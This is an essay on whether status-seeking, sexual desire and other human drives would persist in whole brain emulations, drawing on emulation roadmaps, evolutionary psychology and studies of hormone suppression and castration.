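# Would status-seeking, sexual desire and other human values persist in digital minds?

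## What it means for a motive to survive in a digital mind

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a person's mind into a computer. A laboratory would scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model, which would think and act much as the person did. Nobody can do this with a human brain today. Suppose that a laboratory eventually can, and that Marta volunteers. She is a 42-year-old trial lawyer who loves to be admired, hates to lose a case and enjoys sex. Would the model still have these motives?

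Some writers expect that human motives would not survive in a digital mind, or not for long, because people need food, safety and a mate as animals, and a program needs none of them. Others expect that these motives would survive, because people pursue sex and status for their own sake, and a faithful copy of a person would keep doing so. The two groups can easily misunderstand each other, since "losing" a motive can mean several different things.

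### What the copy has to get right

A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer. One kind is an emulation, or upload, which is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) say that a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches its internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

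They give this a simple mathematical form. If x(t) is the brain's state at time t and I is the input it receives, its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and its behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state and turns the same inputs into the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its update rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Marta's motives belong to f and x because they are part of how her brain gets from one state to the next, while what she says about them is only output.

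Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so a question about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out would probably get a plausible invention. The same goes for desire. A model of Marta's diary could produce a fine paragraph about how badly she wants to win on Thursday, and the paragraph would be poor evidence that anything in the machine wants to win. (An emulation of a human brain is much further off than a diary model. Zanichelli and colleagues put human-scale work at the proof-of-concept stage.)

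Survival also comes in degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species from one that resembles a particular brain more than any other. An emulation of Marta could meet the first standard, with an ordinary human sex drive, and still lack her tastes or her peculiar need to beat her brother at cards. No sensible standard requires an emulation to make every choice the original would have made, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that it stay within the range expected from the original under the same noise.

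This section assumes that an emulation can have desires, meaning internal states that steer its attention, effort and choices. Whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is still Marta are further questions, which *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) treats separately. We can ask what it would pursue without answering either.

### Drives outlast their functions

A drive is a mechanism in the brain and body that makes an animal want something, such as food, sex or rank. Its evolved function is the effect on survival or reproduction that led natural selection to favour it. The two are easy to confuse, but the difference is important.

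In much of the world, the human taste for sugar has outlasted the scarcity that shaped it. For most of human history sugar and fat were scarce, and their calories helped people live long enough to raise children, so selection favoured brains that found sweet things delicious. People now eat ice cream even when the calories harm them, and they drink diet cola, which is sweet but provides almost no calories.

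Evolutionary psychologists say that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness. People eating ice cream, for example, don't calculate how many descendants it will bring. Over many generations, selection built mechanisms with immediate goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, and those mechanisms now produce behaviour in whatever circumstances the organism encounters. Symons (1990) makes the related point in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its design and about how that design's advantages helped it spread, not about how many children a particular person has.

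A critic might answer that this confuses two levels of explanation. A chess program only executes instructions, but executing them is how it goes about winning, and perhaps animals go about having offspring in the same indirect way. That is fair while an animal lives in surroundings like those in which selection shaped it. Once the surroundings change, as they would drastically for an emulation, the instructions keep running whether or not they still lead to offspring.

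So we cannot infer whether Marta's emulation wants sex just from the fact that it cannot become pregnant. On most of the occasions when Marta wanted sex, she very likely had no thought of pregnancy, or thought of it only as something to avoid.

The sugar case is only limited evidence that motives would survive uploading. The person drinking diet cola still has a tongue, a gut and a living brain, so the mechanism is intact and only its function is gone. A copy might lack part of the mechanism, and the argument that drives vanish without a body is strongest when it rests on this possibility.

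A value is something a person cares about and would endorse on reflection. It may rest on a drive, conflict with one, or come from learning. Marta enjoys flattery and thinks somewhat less of herself for it. She also cares about fair trials. Her brain is unlikely to have a mechanism specifically for that value, although wanting the respect of older lawyers may well have helped her learn it. A copy of her could keep the value after losing the drive that helped her learn it, or still enjoy flattery but no longer be embarrassed by it.

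### Why status and sex may fare differently

Marta's wish for admiration and her wish to win are both about status. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) defines status as the relative degree to which a person receives deference, influence, attention and access to valued resources. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes two forms of status, dominance, which is rank that someone takes by force or threat, and prestige, which is rank that others freely grant for skill or merit.

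Psychologists had disagreed about whether people gain influence both through dominance (intimidating others) and through prestige (earning their respect). One school held that groups give influence to competent and generous members and that bullying doesn't work. Another thought that human rank was based on intimidation. Cheng and colleagues gave groups of strangers a task, had them rate one another afterwards, and measured how much each person had influenced the others. Dominant people and prestigious people both gained influence, though the groups liked only the prestigious ones. In a follow-up experiment, eye tracking showed that new participants watching clips of the groups looked more at both kinds of high-ranking people. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found almost no correlation between dominance and prestige (an average of about −0.03).

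A digital mind might therefore keep one form of status-seeking, dominance or prestige, without the other. Dominance requires some power to harm others, and running minds on computers would not remove that power. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes a hypothetical virus that tortures an emulated person until somebody pays a ransom. On Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige, people evolved to defer to the skilled because deference gave them time near someone worth copying. If emulations could one day install a skill as they install software, deference would no longer serve that purpose. By the reasoning of the sugar case, Marta might still enjoy being looked up to.

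Rank is also a positional good, meaning its value depends on having more or better than others, so not everyone can have plenty of it. In a firm of a hundred lawyers with distinct ranks, the average rank is 50.5 whether they share one small office or each own a simulated palace.

Sexual pleasure mostly doesn't depend on rank, though some part of sexual desire is plainly about being chosen over a rival. Software might supply every emulation with a convincing partner at once, but it could never supply every emulation with first place. Abundance could therefore satisfy a good deal of sexual desire while leaving ambition as strong as before. The two motives also face different risks, so the answer may not be the same for both. Sexual desire seems to rely more heavily on hormones and signals from the body, which puts it at greater risk from a careless copy. Ambition needs an audience, and an emulation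 that runs alone has nobody to outrank.

### Four ways for a motive to disappear

The most obvious danger is that the model leaves out part of the mechanism. Hunger and thirst, for example, depend on chemical signals from the body that reach the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an emulation would have to include some of the body's chemistry. They estimate the full list at perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, and think simulating them would take a modest amount of computing power compared with simulating the brain itself. If the builders leave out the sex hormones, Marta's copy might remember desire clearly but not feel it. They might also leave out neuromodulators, the chemical signals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current brain models still mostly omit them.

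Mechanisms could also be left out to save money. Linssen and Koene note that each added mechanism costs money to measure and to run, and they expect different providers to make different trade-offs. They propose batteries of tests to compare each copy with its original, but most of the tests they describe concern memory, perception, reasoning, language and similar abilities. A copy could do very well on those tests despite having lost all ambition, and the loss could go undetected unless someone also tested for ambition.

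If only the environment changes, the copy keeps the whole mechanism behind a motive, but nothing triggers it. Suppose Marta's emulation spends its days alone checking contracts, with no jury to charm, no opponent and nobody attractive around. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, f is intact and I has changed. Her competitiveness is dormant, and an afternoon in a courtroom might bring it back, which it couldn't do if the mechanism were missing.

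Linssen and Koene think it reasonable to expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift after an upload, because leaving one's body behind is such a radical change. They therefore suggest testing people directly after the procedure, before their new life has had time to change them. This is particularly useful for motives. If Marta's ambition is missing on the first morning, the first explanation to consider is the copying, whereas if it fades over ten years, the first explanations to consider are how she has been living and what somebody has done to her code.

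The last possibility is deliberate editing, where the owner removes a motive even though the copy is faithful and the triggers are everywhere. Marta's emulation might decide that sexual frustration is ruining its evenings and switch the drive off. Linssen and Koene note that emulation would create a lot of freedom to modify the model, and they compare some of the changes to today's drugs for improving thought. The difference between drives and values matters in practice here, because the emulation would use some of its motives to judge the others.

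Selection among copies can change a population without changing any individual in it. Some kinds of emulation attract more copying or funding than others, so the mix changes. In a made-up example, half the emulations have a sex drive and half don't. Customers find the sexless ones slightly less distracted, so in each round of copying their numbers grow by a factor 10 per cent larger than that of the others. After fifty rounds they outnumber the others by 1.1 to the power 50, or about 117 to 1. Marta's emulation may still be running, exactly as lustful as on the day of the scan, but emulations like it have become rare. Linssen and Koene suggest that competition for finite resources could be enough to drive this general kind of evolutionary process, although they have in mind trade-offs between cost and performance and do not discuss sex or status. Selection could also favour the old motives.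 If ambitious emulations won more contracts, they would come to outnumber the rest in the same way.

Given these four, the claim that a faithful copy would keep its drives seems true but not very informative. It is almost true by definition, because a model that lacked Marta's ambition would not be a faithful model of Marta. The claim rules out the loss of drives through bad copying, but we can infer very little from it about the following thirty years.

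### Wanting, acting and minding

Whether a motive survives is a separate question from whether anyone should regret its loss. Marta might be glad to lose her envy, and her friends might be glad too, but then find her duller company. Someone can predict that status-seeking will persist in digital minds without recommending it, and anyone who predicts that sexual desire will fade still needs an argument that this would be a pity.

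Wanting is also different from acting. Marta's emulation could want sex every day and never have it, because it lacks a simulated body or a partner, or because the company that owns the hardware forbids it. It could also fight for promotion without caring about promotion, if losing meant that somebody would switch it off. An observer who had only a log of its behaviour would misjudge both motives. To identify them correctly, the observer would have to examine the mechanism behind the behaviour, or lift the ban or remove the threat and see what the emulation does.

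## A mind copied without its body

Marta's emulation starts its life with no stomach, no womb and no body that could starve. People who expect it to lose interest in sex and in winning usually begin from this fact. Their argument has a simple structure:

1. Human drives exist to meet the needs of a body and to win mates.
2. An emulation has no body to keep alive and no use for a mate.
3. A drive fades once it no longer serves a need.
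4. So power, status and sex would lose their hold on an emulation.

The argument is at least thirty years old. In *Re: Hedonism*, Sandberg (1996) replied to a mailing-list message by Ira Brodsky, who wrote that nobody can conquer death while remaining "a slave to physical needs/desires". Brodsky doubted that a person who had become pure intellect would miss such needs and desires.

Later defenders often appeal to Maslow's pyramid, which ranks human needs, with food and safety near the bottom and esteem near the top. They say people mostly live to satisfy the lower levels, so a being that never felt hungry or tired would be a new kind of agent with different wants. Another version of the argument is that a creature that dies easily gains a lot from affection, because affection moves others to look after it. A program has less to fear from death, so it would supposedly care less about affection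 and more about things like getting a better body.

Some wants do disappear like this. Marta wants a parking space near the courthouse only because she has a car, so an emulation of her without a car would stop wanting the space. Philosophers call a want instrumental when a person has it for the sake of something else. The argument would also apply to sex and status if Marta wanted them only as a means to food, safety or children.

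### Does a useless drive fade?

It is roughly true that drives evolved to meet bodily needs, but people acting on those drives are mostly not trying to meet those needs. This is a problem for the argument, because Marta stops wanting the parking space when her own reasons for wanting it no longer apply, and the evolved functions of her drives are not among her reasons.

As a defender might point out, sleeping, eating, exercise and sex do take up much of the day, and much of the rest goes on earning the money to pay for them. But if a monthly bill for computing replaced Marta's rent and groceries, and the rest of her mind stayed the same, it's hard to see why she would forgive the rival who beat her in March. She thinks about him most evenings, and about her rent for perhaps ten minutes a month.

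An emulation still has needs, though not the particular ones that human drives evolved to meet. Its hardware is in effect a new body, which needs electricity, cooling and repair, and which an enemy could seize or smash.

The remaining premise is that a drive fades when it no longer serves a need, and the best evidence for it comes from evolution. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala describes a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying itself. He repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything except reproduce, and after 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. Sotala also gives the example of a sighted fish in a lightless cave, whose descendants lose their sight within a few thousand years.

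But both examples describe changes in populations, not in individuals. Copying errors produced some shorter strands, which replicated faster and came to dominate the dish. As Sotala points out, a fish that swims into a cave keeps its eyes until it dies. A useless trait disappears only when there are many generations of copies, the copies differ, and the trait puts its carriers at a disadvantage. A single emulation of Marta that runs for thirty years meets none of these conditions. A population of competing copies might meet all of them, and Sotala's warning is about such populations.

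Behaviour can fade within one lifetime through a process psychologists call extinction. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses it less and less once the food stops coming. Similarly, if Marta's emulation flirted for a year and nobody flirted back, it would probably flirt less. However, extinction depends on the loss of a reward, which is different from the behaviour's evolved function. Rats will press a lever for water sweetened with saccharin, which gives them no calories. So extinction is a reason to expect some drives to weaken in a lonely emulation, but not to expect sexual desire to weaken merely because sex no longer produces children.

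### Why drives respond to cues

Evolutionary psychologists reply more generally that natural selection could not give animals a way to detect reproductive success directly, because the outcome of a choice might not appear for years, or until the next generation. It could only favour brains that responded to signs of likely success that an animal could sense at the time. A healthy face, for instance, tended to indicate a fertile partner. Drives respond to these signs, which psychologists call cues.

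The strength of a desire depends on the cues that reach the brain and the state of the brain and body, such as the time since the last meal. A rule in the brain turns these inputs into wanting. The desire's evolved function explains why selection produced that rule, but it isn't one of the inputs. If uploading makes reproduction impossible but leaves the rule, the cues and the state unchanged, the desire will be exactly as strong as before.

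Contraception removes the function of sex but leaves the cues in place, and people who use it still want sex. Pornography also removes the partner, yet a pattern of coloured dots on a screen can still arouse people. People also give parental care to puppies, which carry none of their genes. Pornography seems especially close to an emulation's situation because the cue already comes from a computer. The only new step would be to send it to a simulated visual system instead of eyes.

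Status cues are mostly social. People laugh at Marta's jokes, ask for her advice and go quiet when she starts speaking. They also look at her more, which Cheng and colleagues' eye-tracking results suggest is a fairly good sign of rank. An emulation with coworkers could receive all of these cues by voice or video, and many of them by text.

This seems to me a decisive reply to the claim that drives fade *because* their functions have gone. But it holds only if the emulation contains the rule, receives the cues, and has the right bodily state or a substitute for it, and any of these conditions could fail.

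### What a perfect copy would keep

A man who has been quadriplegic all his life can love his wife. Suppose surgeons replace his brain with an ideal emulation of it and connect the emulation to the nerves that his brain used. He would surely still love her, because everything that happened in his brain when he loved her would still happen in the emulation.

If a doctor put Marta on a steady drip of cocaine, her values would probably shift because the drug changes what happens in her brain. An accurate emulation would change in the same way if somebody simulated the drug. The example therefore supports the view that values come from the brain alone, though someone might use it to argue the opposite, since Marta would have the same brain before and after.

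The objection is better when it appeals to culture. A baby who grew up among cannibals would have different values from the same baby among the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect. This is true, and it's a good reason to expect an emulation's values to drift as its surroundings change. But Marta grew up before the scan, and her brain already holds the results. (The Shakers are an awkward example for anyone who thinks that surroundings easily abolish a drive. They had a rule against sex, and presumably they needed one.)

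So a faithful emulation of Marta wakes up wanting what Marta wanted. During its first minute, its values can change only if someone edits them or it has an experience that would have changed hers too. Whether it would still have those values after nearly two years of continuous running is an open question.

Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, makes the same claim, writing that uploads "will have all the same desires and drives as a human". He expects them to be upset if anyone treats them as slaves, whatever they run on. He also says the technical details hardly matter, and that an upload might even be a model trained on large amounts of statistical data about a person, with nothing inside it that resembles a brain. This last claim goes too far, because the argument about the quadriplegic man depends on the emulation copying the causes of his love. A statistical model, like the one trained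 on a diary, might copy only what he says about it.

Some defenders of the vanishing argument would accept that an exact simulation of a person, with all the usual human limitations, would probably want the same things as that person. They could still insist that software isn't human and that its hunger is only simulated. They may be right, but then they are no longer predicting that the emulation will stop looking for food.

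### What the body contributes

The quadriplegic man feels little of his body, but it still sends hormones to his brain through the blood, so his case doesn't show what would happen to a mind without those signals. The argument that human values would vanish in a digital mind is much more plausible when it starts from the loss of these signals rather than the loss of bodily needs.

Hunger is the clearest example. An empty stomach releases a hormone called ghrelin, which increases appetite, and fat tissue releases leptin, which reduces it. The gut also has its own nervous system, with 200 to 600 million neurons, and can run digestion without the brain. Sexual desire depends partly on hormones from the ovaries, testes and adrenal glands, and arousal depends partly on sensation from the skin and genitals. The best human evidence on how much each of these matters comes from people who have lost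 them. In the formula above, these signals enter through S and C. A scan of Marta's brain would capture the rule that responds to leptin but not the fat that makes it.

Some evolutionary thinkers go further and say that the body has its own values, called *embodied values*. A thermostat has a goal in a thin sense, since it keeps a room within a range of temperatures. The body similarly keeps its temperature, blood sugar and acidity within narrow ranges, and it fights early cancers that the person never notices. The brain makes up only about 2 per cent of the body's weight.

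The percentages don't show very much, because an organ's weight is a poor guide to its effect on what a person wants. The gut makes about 90 per cent of the body's serotonin, for example, but serotonin in the blood hardly enters the brain, so the figure is weak evidence that the gut affects mood. Calling the body's goals for blood sugar and acidity "values" also stretches the word, because most people have never thought about them. An emulation could lack these goals without losing anything that Marta had wanted.

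But a better argument for embodied values is that brain and body can disagree. A girl with anorexia may be determined not to eat while her body produces every signal of starvation. A copy of her brain without those signals would keep her determination without the bodily opposition to it. In a milder case, Marta's ambition currently competes with hunger, tiredness and a bad back, which together get her out of the office by nine. Without them, her emulation might work through the night. The copy would then strive for status more than the original, even though the drive itself was no stronger.

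*The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* holds that uploading would require a working replica of a whole human body and brain, living among people. That might be a reasonable standard for whether Marta herself has survived, but it's much too demanding for whether the machine wants anything, since people keep many of their motives through paralysis, amputation and years of isolation.

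### No body, a simulated body or a robot

How much of the bodily signal an emulation receives depends on what its builders attach to the brain model.

A good model of the hypothalamus includes a variable for the level of the hormone leptin, and that variable needs a value even if the emulation has no body. Setting it to zero might leave the emulation constantly hungry, because very low leptin signals starvation to a human brain. People born unable to make the hormone are ravenously hungry. If the builders instead chose the level of a well-fed person, hunger should mostly subside. An emulation without a body is therefore more like one whose body has frozen in a single state, and the builders' choice of state would determine how strong each drive was.

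An early transhumanist proposal about uploading anticipated two opposite problems. It compared an uploaded person's drives to a phantom limb, which can keep hurting after amputation. It also warned that the person might have no motivation left, and no particular reason to explore the universe rather than hide in an archive until the universe ended.

Sandberg thought that a purely intellectual human mind was impossible, because no mind derived from a human could work without its circuits for emotion and motivation and a good deal of processing in the brainstem. He mentioned the habenula, a tiny structure that helps animals learn from disappointment, as something an uploaded person would not want to lose. If he is right, builders who deleted Marta's drives would turn her from a brilliant lawyer into a worse one, or one who never started work on a case.

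A simulated body avoids most of these problems by supplying the brain with changing signals. Marta's emulation could get hungry at noon, eat a simulated sandwich and feel full. It could have simulated skin and hormones, and a sex life. Sandberg expected uploaded people to live this way, as emulated physical beings who could also change their shape very freely. The emulation could still get hungry even if food were free and starvation impossible. A student who has never missed a meal still has a hunger drive, which subsides after each meal only because the meal has satisfied it. The weakness of this design is that somebody controls the signals, and an emulation that could make itself feel full at will might stop eating.

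The third possibility is a robot body in the physical world. The robot would need energy and could be damaged, so the emulation would again have something like bodily needs, though it would not necessarily feel them as drives. If the builders had not connected the battery gauge to the model's hunger circuits, Marta's emulation would worry about a battery at 5 per cent roughly as she worries about her phone's, without feeling hungry. Similarly, without suitable sensors in the robot's skin and suitable hormone levels in the model, the emulation might feel little during sex, even with a willing partner.

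Comparing an emulation that has a robot body with one that has a simulated body would distinguish the two theories. The robot has real needs but may lack the original body's signals, while the simulated body has those signals but doesn't need food. If drives depend on needs, the emulation with the robot body should be hungrier, but if they depend on cues and bodily signals, the one with the simulated body should be. Nobody can run this experiment, but the evidence from saccharin and contraception strongly favours the second prediction.

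Ambition differs much less between the designs. Praise, insults and promotions reach Marta mainly through her eyes and ears, and an emulation with only a text channel could still learn that it had come second. It might lack the pounding heart that goes with winning, and some of the pleasure too, but I expect it would still want to win.

### What would still be scarce

People who argue that human values like status-seeking would vanish in digital minds often support this by imagining a digital world of unlimited plenty. If anyone can have a simulated palace for free, they reason, there will be nothing left to compete for.

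Simulated palaces might indeed be cheap, but the computing that runs the emulations would not be free. Suppose that a data centre can run a thousand emulations at the speed of a human brain. If each of them wanted to think ten times faster, it could run only a hundred. Marta's emulation would have an excellent reason to want the extra speed, because a lawyer with ten days to prepare for tomorrow's hearing has a large advantage over a lawyer with one. If her opponent bought the same speed, the advantage would disappear and both would have to pay for it. Memory would be limited in the same way, though probably less tightly. (How tight these limits became would depend largely on how quickly emulations multiplied.)

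In *What will happen to humanity after we upload our brains?*, Newitz and Dvorsky disagree about how much demand for computing might grow. Dvorsky expects a civilization of uploaded minds to have an "insatiable need for computational power" and to turn more and more matter into computers. Newitz replies that minds with any ethical sense would limit their own expansion. Computing would be scarce under either view, because either demand would keep catching up with supply or the uploaded minds would have to ration what they had.

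More hardware would not relieve the shortage of attention. When twelve jurors listen to Marta for an hour, they give her twelve hours of attention that nobody else can have. If each mind can attend to only one other mind at a time, the average mind can receive at most one hour of attention per hour. Running everyone faster wouldn't help, because it would increase the hours of attention people could give and the hours in which they wanted it equally.

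Dearnaley thinks that virtual abundance wouldn't satisfy the desire for rank, which is scarce by definition. People want power, security, the admiration of their near-peers and the ability to make others behave as they see fit. He therefore rejects the idea that virtual dictators would be harmless because all they want is virtual palaces, food and servants. He observes that dictators don't generally retire once they have a nice country house.

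Dictators are not typical people, and their reluctance to retire is ambiguous evidence even about dictators. As Dearnaley notes, a ruler who has made so many enemies may not be safe without power. Such a ruler might stay in office despite being sick of it. Dearnaley's list of desires is more persuasive than his example of dictators. A program can supply a palace, but it cannot supply the admiration of Marta's actual colleagues, which only they can give.

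The reply about cues faces a difficulty, because if the desire for status responds to cues, software could produce the cues without the status. It could fill a simulated courtroom with adoring spectators, as pornography supplies a sexual cue without a partner. I think this would partly work, but Marta's emulation would know that the spectators were fake, and people seem to care a great deal about whether praise is sincere. Fake applause would therefore probably weaken ambition without satisfying it.

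The transhumanist proposal that compared lost drives to phantom limbs also assumed that uploaded minds would face scarcity. It recommended connecting hunger and thirst to what these minds would need, so that they would crave memory, processor cycles and electrical power the way people crave fat and sugar. It even recommended retraining sexual desire to respond to economic success. This would be a strange way to live, but the reasoning is sound. An emulation could badly need processor time without craving it, just as it could feel hungry without needing food. Someone would have to connect its drives to its new needs, because this would not happen on its own.

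The vanishing argument partly holds for an emulation without a body if it starts from signals instead of needs. If the builders held the signals behind hunger, thirst and tiredness at the levels of a rested and well-fed person, these drives would probably subside. With low sex hormones and no bodily sensation, a good part of sexual desire might subside too. The mechanisms would remain, and restoring the signals might well revive the drives. The argument gives us almost no reason to expect these changes in an emulation with a good simulated body, and for one with a robot body the answer depends on the wiring. It gives us no reason to expect Marta's emulation to stop caring who won in any of the three designs, as long as there are others to compete with.

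## People who lose sex hormones or bodily sensation

Some people have lost most of their sex hormones or much of their bodily sensation, but not both, and they can say whether they still want sex. Nobody has ever lived without a body, so their answers are the nearest thing to evidence about a copied brain whose builders left out the hormones or the sensation. A man whose doctors shut down his testicles loses most of his sex hormones, but the nerves from his skin still work. A woman who breaks her neck may feel nothing below the shoulders, though her ovaries usually keep releasing hormones.

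### How hormones act on desire

Sex hormones are small molecules that dissolve in fat, so they pass easily from the blood into the brain, where they bind to receptors in neurons. Testosterone can act on its own receptors, or the enzyme aromatase can first turn it into oestradiol, the main oestrogen. More than 80 per cent of the oestradiol in men's blood comes from testosterone, according to Healthy Male, an Australian men's health organisation.

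The enzyme aromatase converts some testosterone to oestradiol in the brain. *Brain Nuclei in the Regulation of Sexual Behavior*, a review, places this conversion in parts of the hypothalamus and the amygdala. There, oestradiol changes how excitable neurons are, promotes the release of dopamine, and alters the activity of genes that help strengthen synapses. Rodents given a drug that blocks aromatase become less sexually motivated, even if they have plenty of testosterone.

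Hormones work mainly by changing how strongly the brain responds to a cue such as an attractive face. Part of this change takes weeks. In *Effects of endogenous testosterone and estradiol on sexual behavior*, a drug cut healthy young men's testosterone to very low levels within a week, but their desire, fantasies and intercourse did not clearly drop until four to six weeks.

The delay complicates Linssen and Koene's suggestion of testing people directly after an upload. Suppose Marta's builders left out her sex hormones but modelled her neurons' slow response to them. Her copy might pass a test of sexual desire on the first morning and fail the same test a month later, and an observer could easily attribute the change to the copy's new way of life instead of the missing hormones.

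### Healthy men without their own hormones

The best experiment on hormones and desire in men is reported in *Gonadal steroids and body composition, strength, and sexual function in men* (Finkelstein et al., 2013). At the time, doctors were treating men for low testosterone without knowing what level was too low, or whether the symptoms came from a lack of testosterone or of oestradiol. The researchers gave 400 healthy men aged 20 to 50 goserelin, an injection that stops the testicles from making hormones, and then replaced the testosterone in different amounts.

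Researchers randomly assigned 198 of the men to rub a placebo gel or 1.25, 2.5, 5 or 10 grams of testosterone gel on their skin every day for 16 weeks. Average testosterone ended up at 44 nanograms per decilitre of blood in men on the placebo, 191 in men on the smallest dose and 337 in men on the next. Healthy young men usually have about 300 to 1,000. The other 202 men had the same treatment plus anastrozole, a drug that stops the enzyme aromatase from converting testosterone into oestradiol, so they could have plenty of testosterone and very little oestradiol.

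Sexual desire generally fell as the dose of testosterone fell. In a commentary on the trial, *Is it Low T’ or Low E’ or Both?*, Gupta reports that desire was also lower in the group that couldn't make oestradiol. If blocking oestradiol had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

This is strong evidence that losing the hormones causes the loss of desire, since the men were healthy and neither chose nor knew their dose. Low mood is also unlikely to explain it. *The effects of pharmacologically induced hypogonadism on mood in healthy men* reports that only a small minority of young men developed depressive symptoms in a similar experiment.

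The trial has some limits. The researchers measured desire by questionnaire, as a secondary outcome, and some men dropped out. Healthy Male reports that the various analyses included 166 to 184 men in the first group and 158 to 174 in the second. The amount of testosterone a man needed to maintain his desire also varied widely. According to The Hospitalist's *Erectile dysfunction, sexual disinterest result from drops in both testosterone and estrogen*, the researchers stopped at 16 weeks to avoid real harm to the volunteers, so the trial can't show what happens after years.

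Oestradiol's role is less settled. In the earlier experiment with young men, it played only a limited role. *The role of testosterone in male sexual function* describes a trial that points to a larger one, in which 114 healthy older men took dihydrotestosterone for two years. This hormone acts powerfully on the testosterone receptor, but aromatase cannot turn it into oestradiol. The men's desire fell, and it recovered when they stopped taking the hormone.

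*Brain Aromatase and the Regulation of Sexual Activity in Male Mice* describes two unusual patients. One was a castrated man who kept a satisfactory sex drive while taking oestrogen and a progestin. The other had very little testosterone and couldn't convert it to oestradiol, as the enzyme aromatase normally does. Neither hormone alone had much effect on his desire, but the two together greatly increased it. Single cases prove little, but on balance the builders of a male emulation would be unwise to simulate testosterone without aromatase.

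### Women without ovarian hormones

Marta is a woman, and the evidence on women is more limited and less clear. *Pharmacologically induced hypogonadism and sexual function in healthy young women and men* (2009) reports an experiment that suppressed sex hormones in 20 healthy men and 20 healthy women. The men got worse in every area of sexual function measured, and testosterone injections returned them to their starting levels. The women's overall scores also fell, but mainly because their orgasms got worse. Neither oestradiol nor progesterone led to a significant improvement.

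With only 20 women, the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall in desire. A larger experiment suggests that it did. When researchers suppressed ovarian function in 72 healthy women for two or three months, the women's sexual interest fell on average, though only four of them had a significant change in mood.

Women's ovaries and adrenal glands also make testosterone, though much less than men's testicles do, and it seems to affect desire. *Testosterone for Low Libido* (Speroff, 2009) discusses a year-long trial of 814 women who had low desire and were not taking oestrogen. A daily dose of 300 micrograms of testosterone through the skin modestly improved their sex lives. The result shows that testosterone can raise desire in such women, but not that a lack of testosterone caused their low desire.

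If Marta's builders set all her sex hormones to zero, we could predict fairly safely that her sex life would get worse. It is harder to predict whether she would lose most of her desire, and harder to predict this for her than for a male colleague.

### Cancer patients and voluntary eunuchs

Some men live without testosterone for years. Testosterone helps prostate cancer grow, so doctors treat advanced cases by removing the testicles or giving drugs that have the same effect. *The sexuality and social performance of androgen-deprived (castrated) men throughout history* (Aucoin and Wassersug, 2006) estimates that more than 40,000 men start this treatment in North America every year. Between 70 and 90 per cent of patients have trouble with erections, and reduced desire is common. By a rough estimate, fewer than a fifth keep anything like their earlier sex life.

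Those figures reflect sexual activity more than desire, since impotence or exhaustion can stop a man from having sex when he still has plenty of desire. SexHealthMatters' *Androgen Deprivation Therapy Doesn’t Always Diminish Sexual Interest in Men* describes men on the treatment who may still want sex for intimacy and emotional closeness.

There are also men who lost their testosterone without having cancer, and their experience is useful evidence. Richard Wassersug, a biologist and one of the researchers behind the historical study, has spent years surveying men who sought castration for no medical reason. He has also had hormone treatment himself, for prostate cancer, and in Times Higher Education's *In becoming a eunuch, I became a better man*, he recounts how his mood plummeted when he started it. The title suggests that he came to think rather well of the change, so a person can apparently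 lose part of a drive and not mind.

*Eunuchs in contemporary society* (Johnson, Brett and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 135 voluntarily castrated men through a website called the Eunuch Archive. A later survey, *Gender preference in the sexual attractions, fantasies, and relationships* (Handy, Jackowich and colleagues, 2016), asked how castration had changed men's sexuality. *Sexual activities, erectile dysfunction, and the use of sexual management strategies* (Wibowo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2016 survey's results for 198 men without working testicles and 91 on castrating drugs. Of these men, 37 per cent said they had sex several times a week, and only about 8 to 11 per cent had become asexual. Between 20 and 30 per cent reported a change in which gender they preferred.

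By these numbers, sexual desire often survives castration, but they come from an atypical group of men. Many visitors to the website find the idea of castration exciting, so they may have had unusual sex drives beforehand. Others sought castration to lower their sexual desire, a reason given by 19 of the 94 men Wibowo and colleagues asked.

Castrated men can also take hormones afterwards, and those who do report a stronger sex drive. Men who see being non-sexual as an advantage are less likely to take them. So a survey that compares eunuchs on hormones with eunuchs off them is partly comparing men who wanted to keep their desire with men who didn't. The same doubts apply to the economist Robin Hanson's use of research on eunuchs in his forecast of a society of emulated workers. The surveys establish that some men keep an active sex life after castration, but we can't infer from them what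 share of ordinary men would.

### Ambition and testosterone

Testosterone might also affect status-seeking. In many animals it rises in the breeding season, when males compete for rank and mates, and in people it can rise during a competition. The question for an emulation is whether testosterone makes people care about rank in the first place.

Nave, Nadler and colleagues (2018), in *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men’s preference for status goods*, gave 125 men a dose of testosterone gel and 118 men a placebo. About four hours later, the men chose between pairs of clothing brands, such as Calvin Klein and Levi's, which differed much more in social rank than in perceived quality. The men on testosterone preferred the higher-ranking brand more strongly than the men on placebo did. The effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen man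 on testosterone would have a stronger taste for high-ranking brands than a randomly chosen man on placebo about 55 times in 100.

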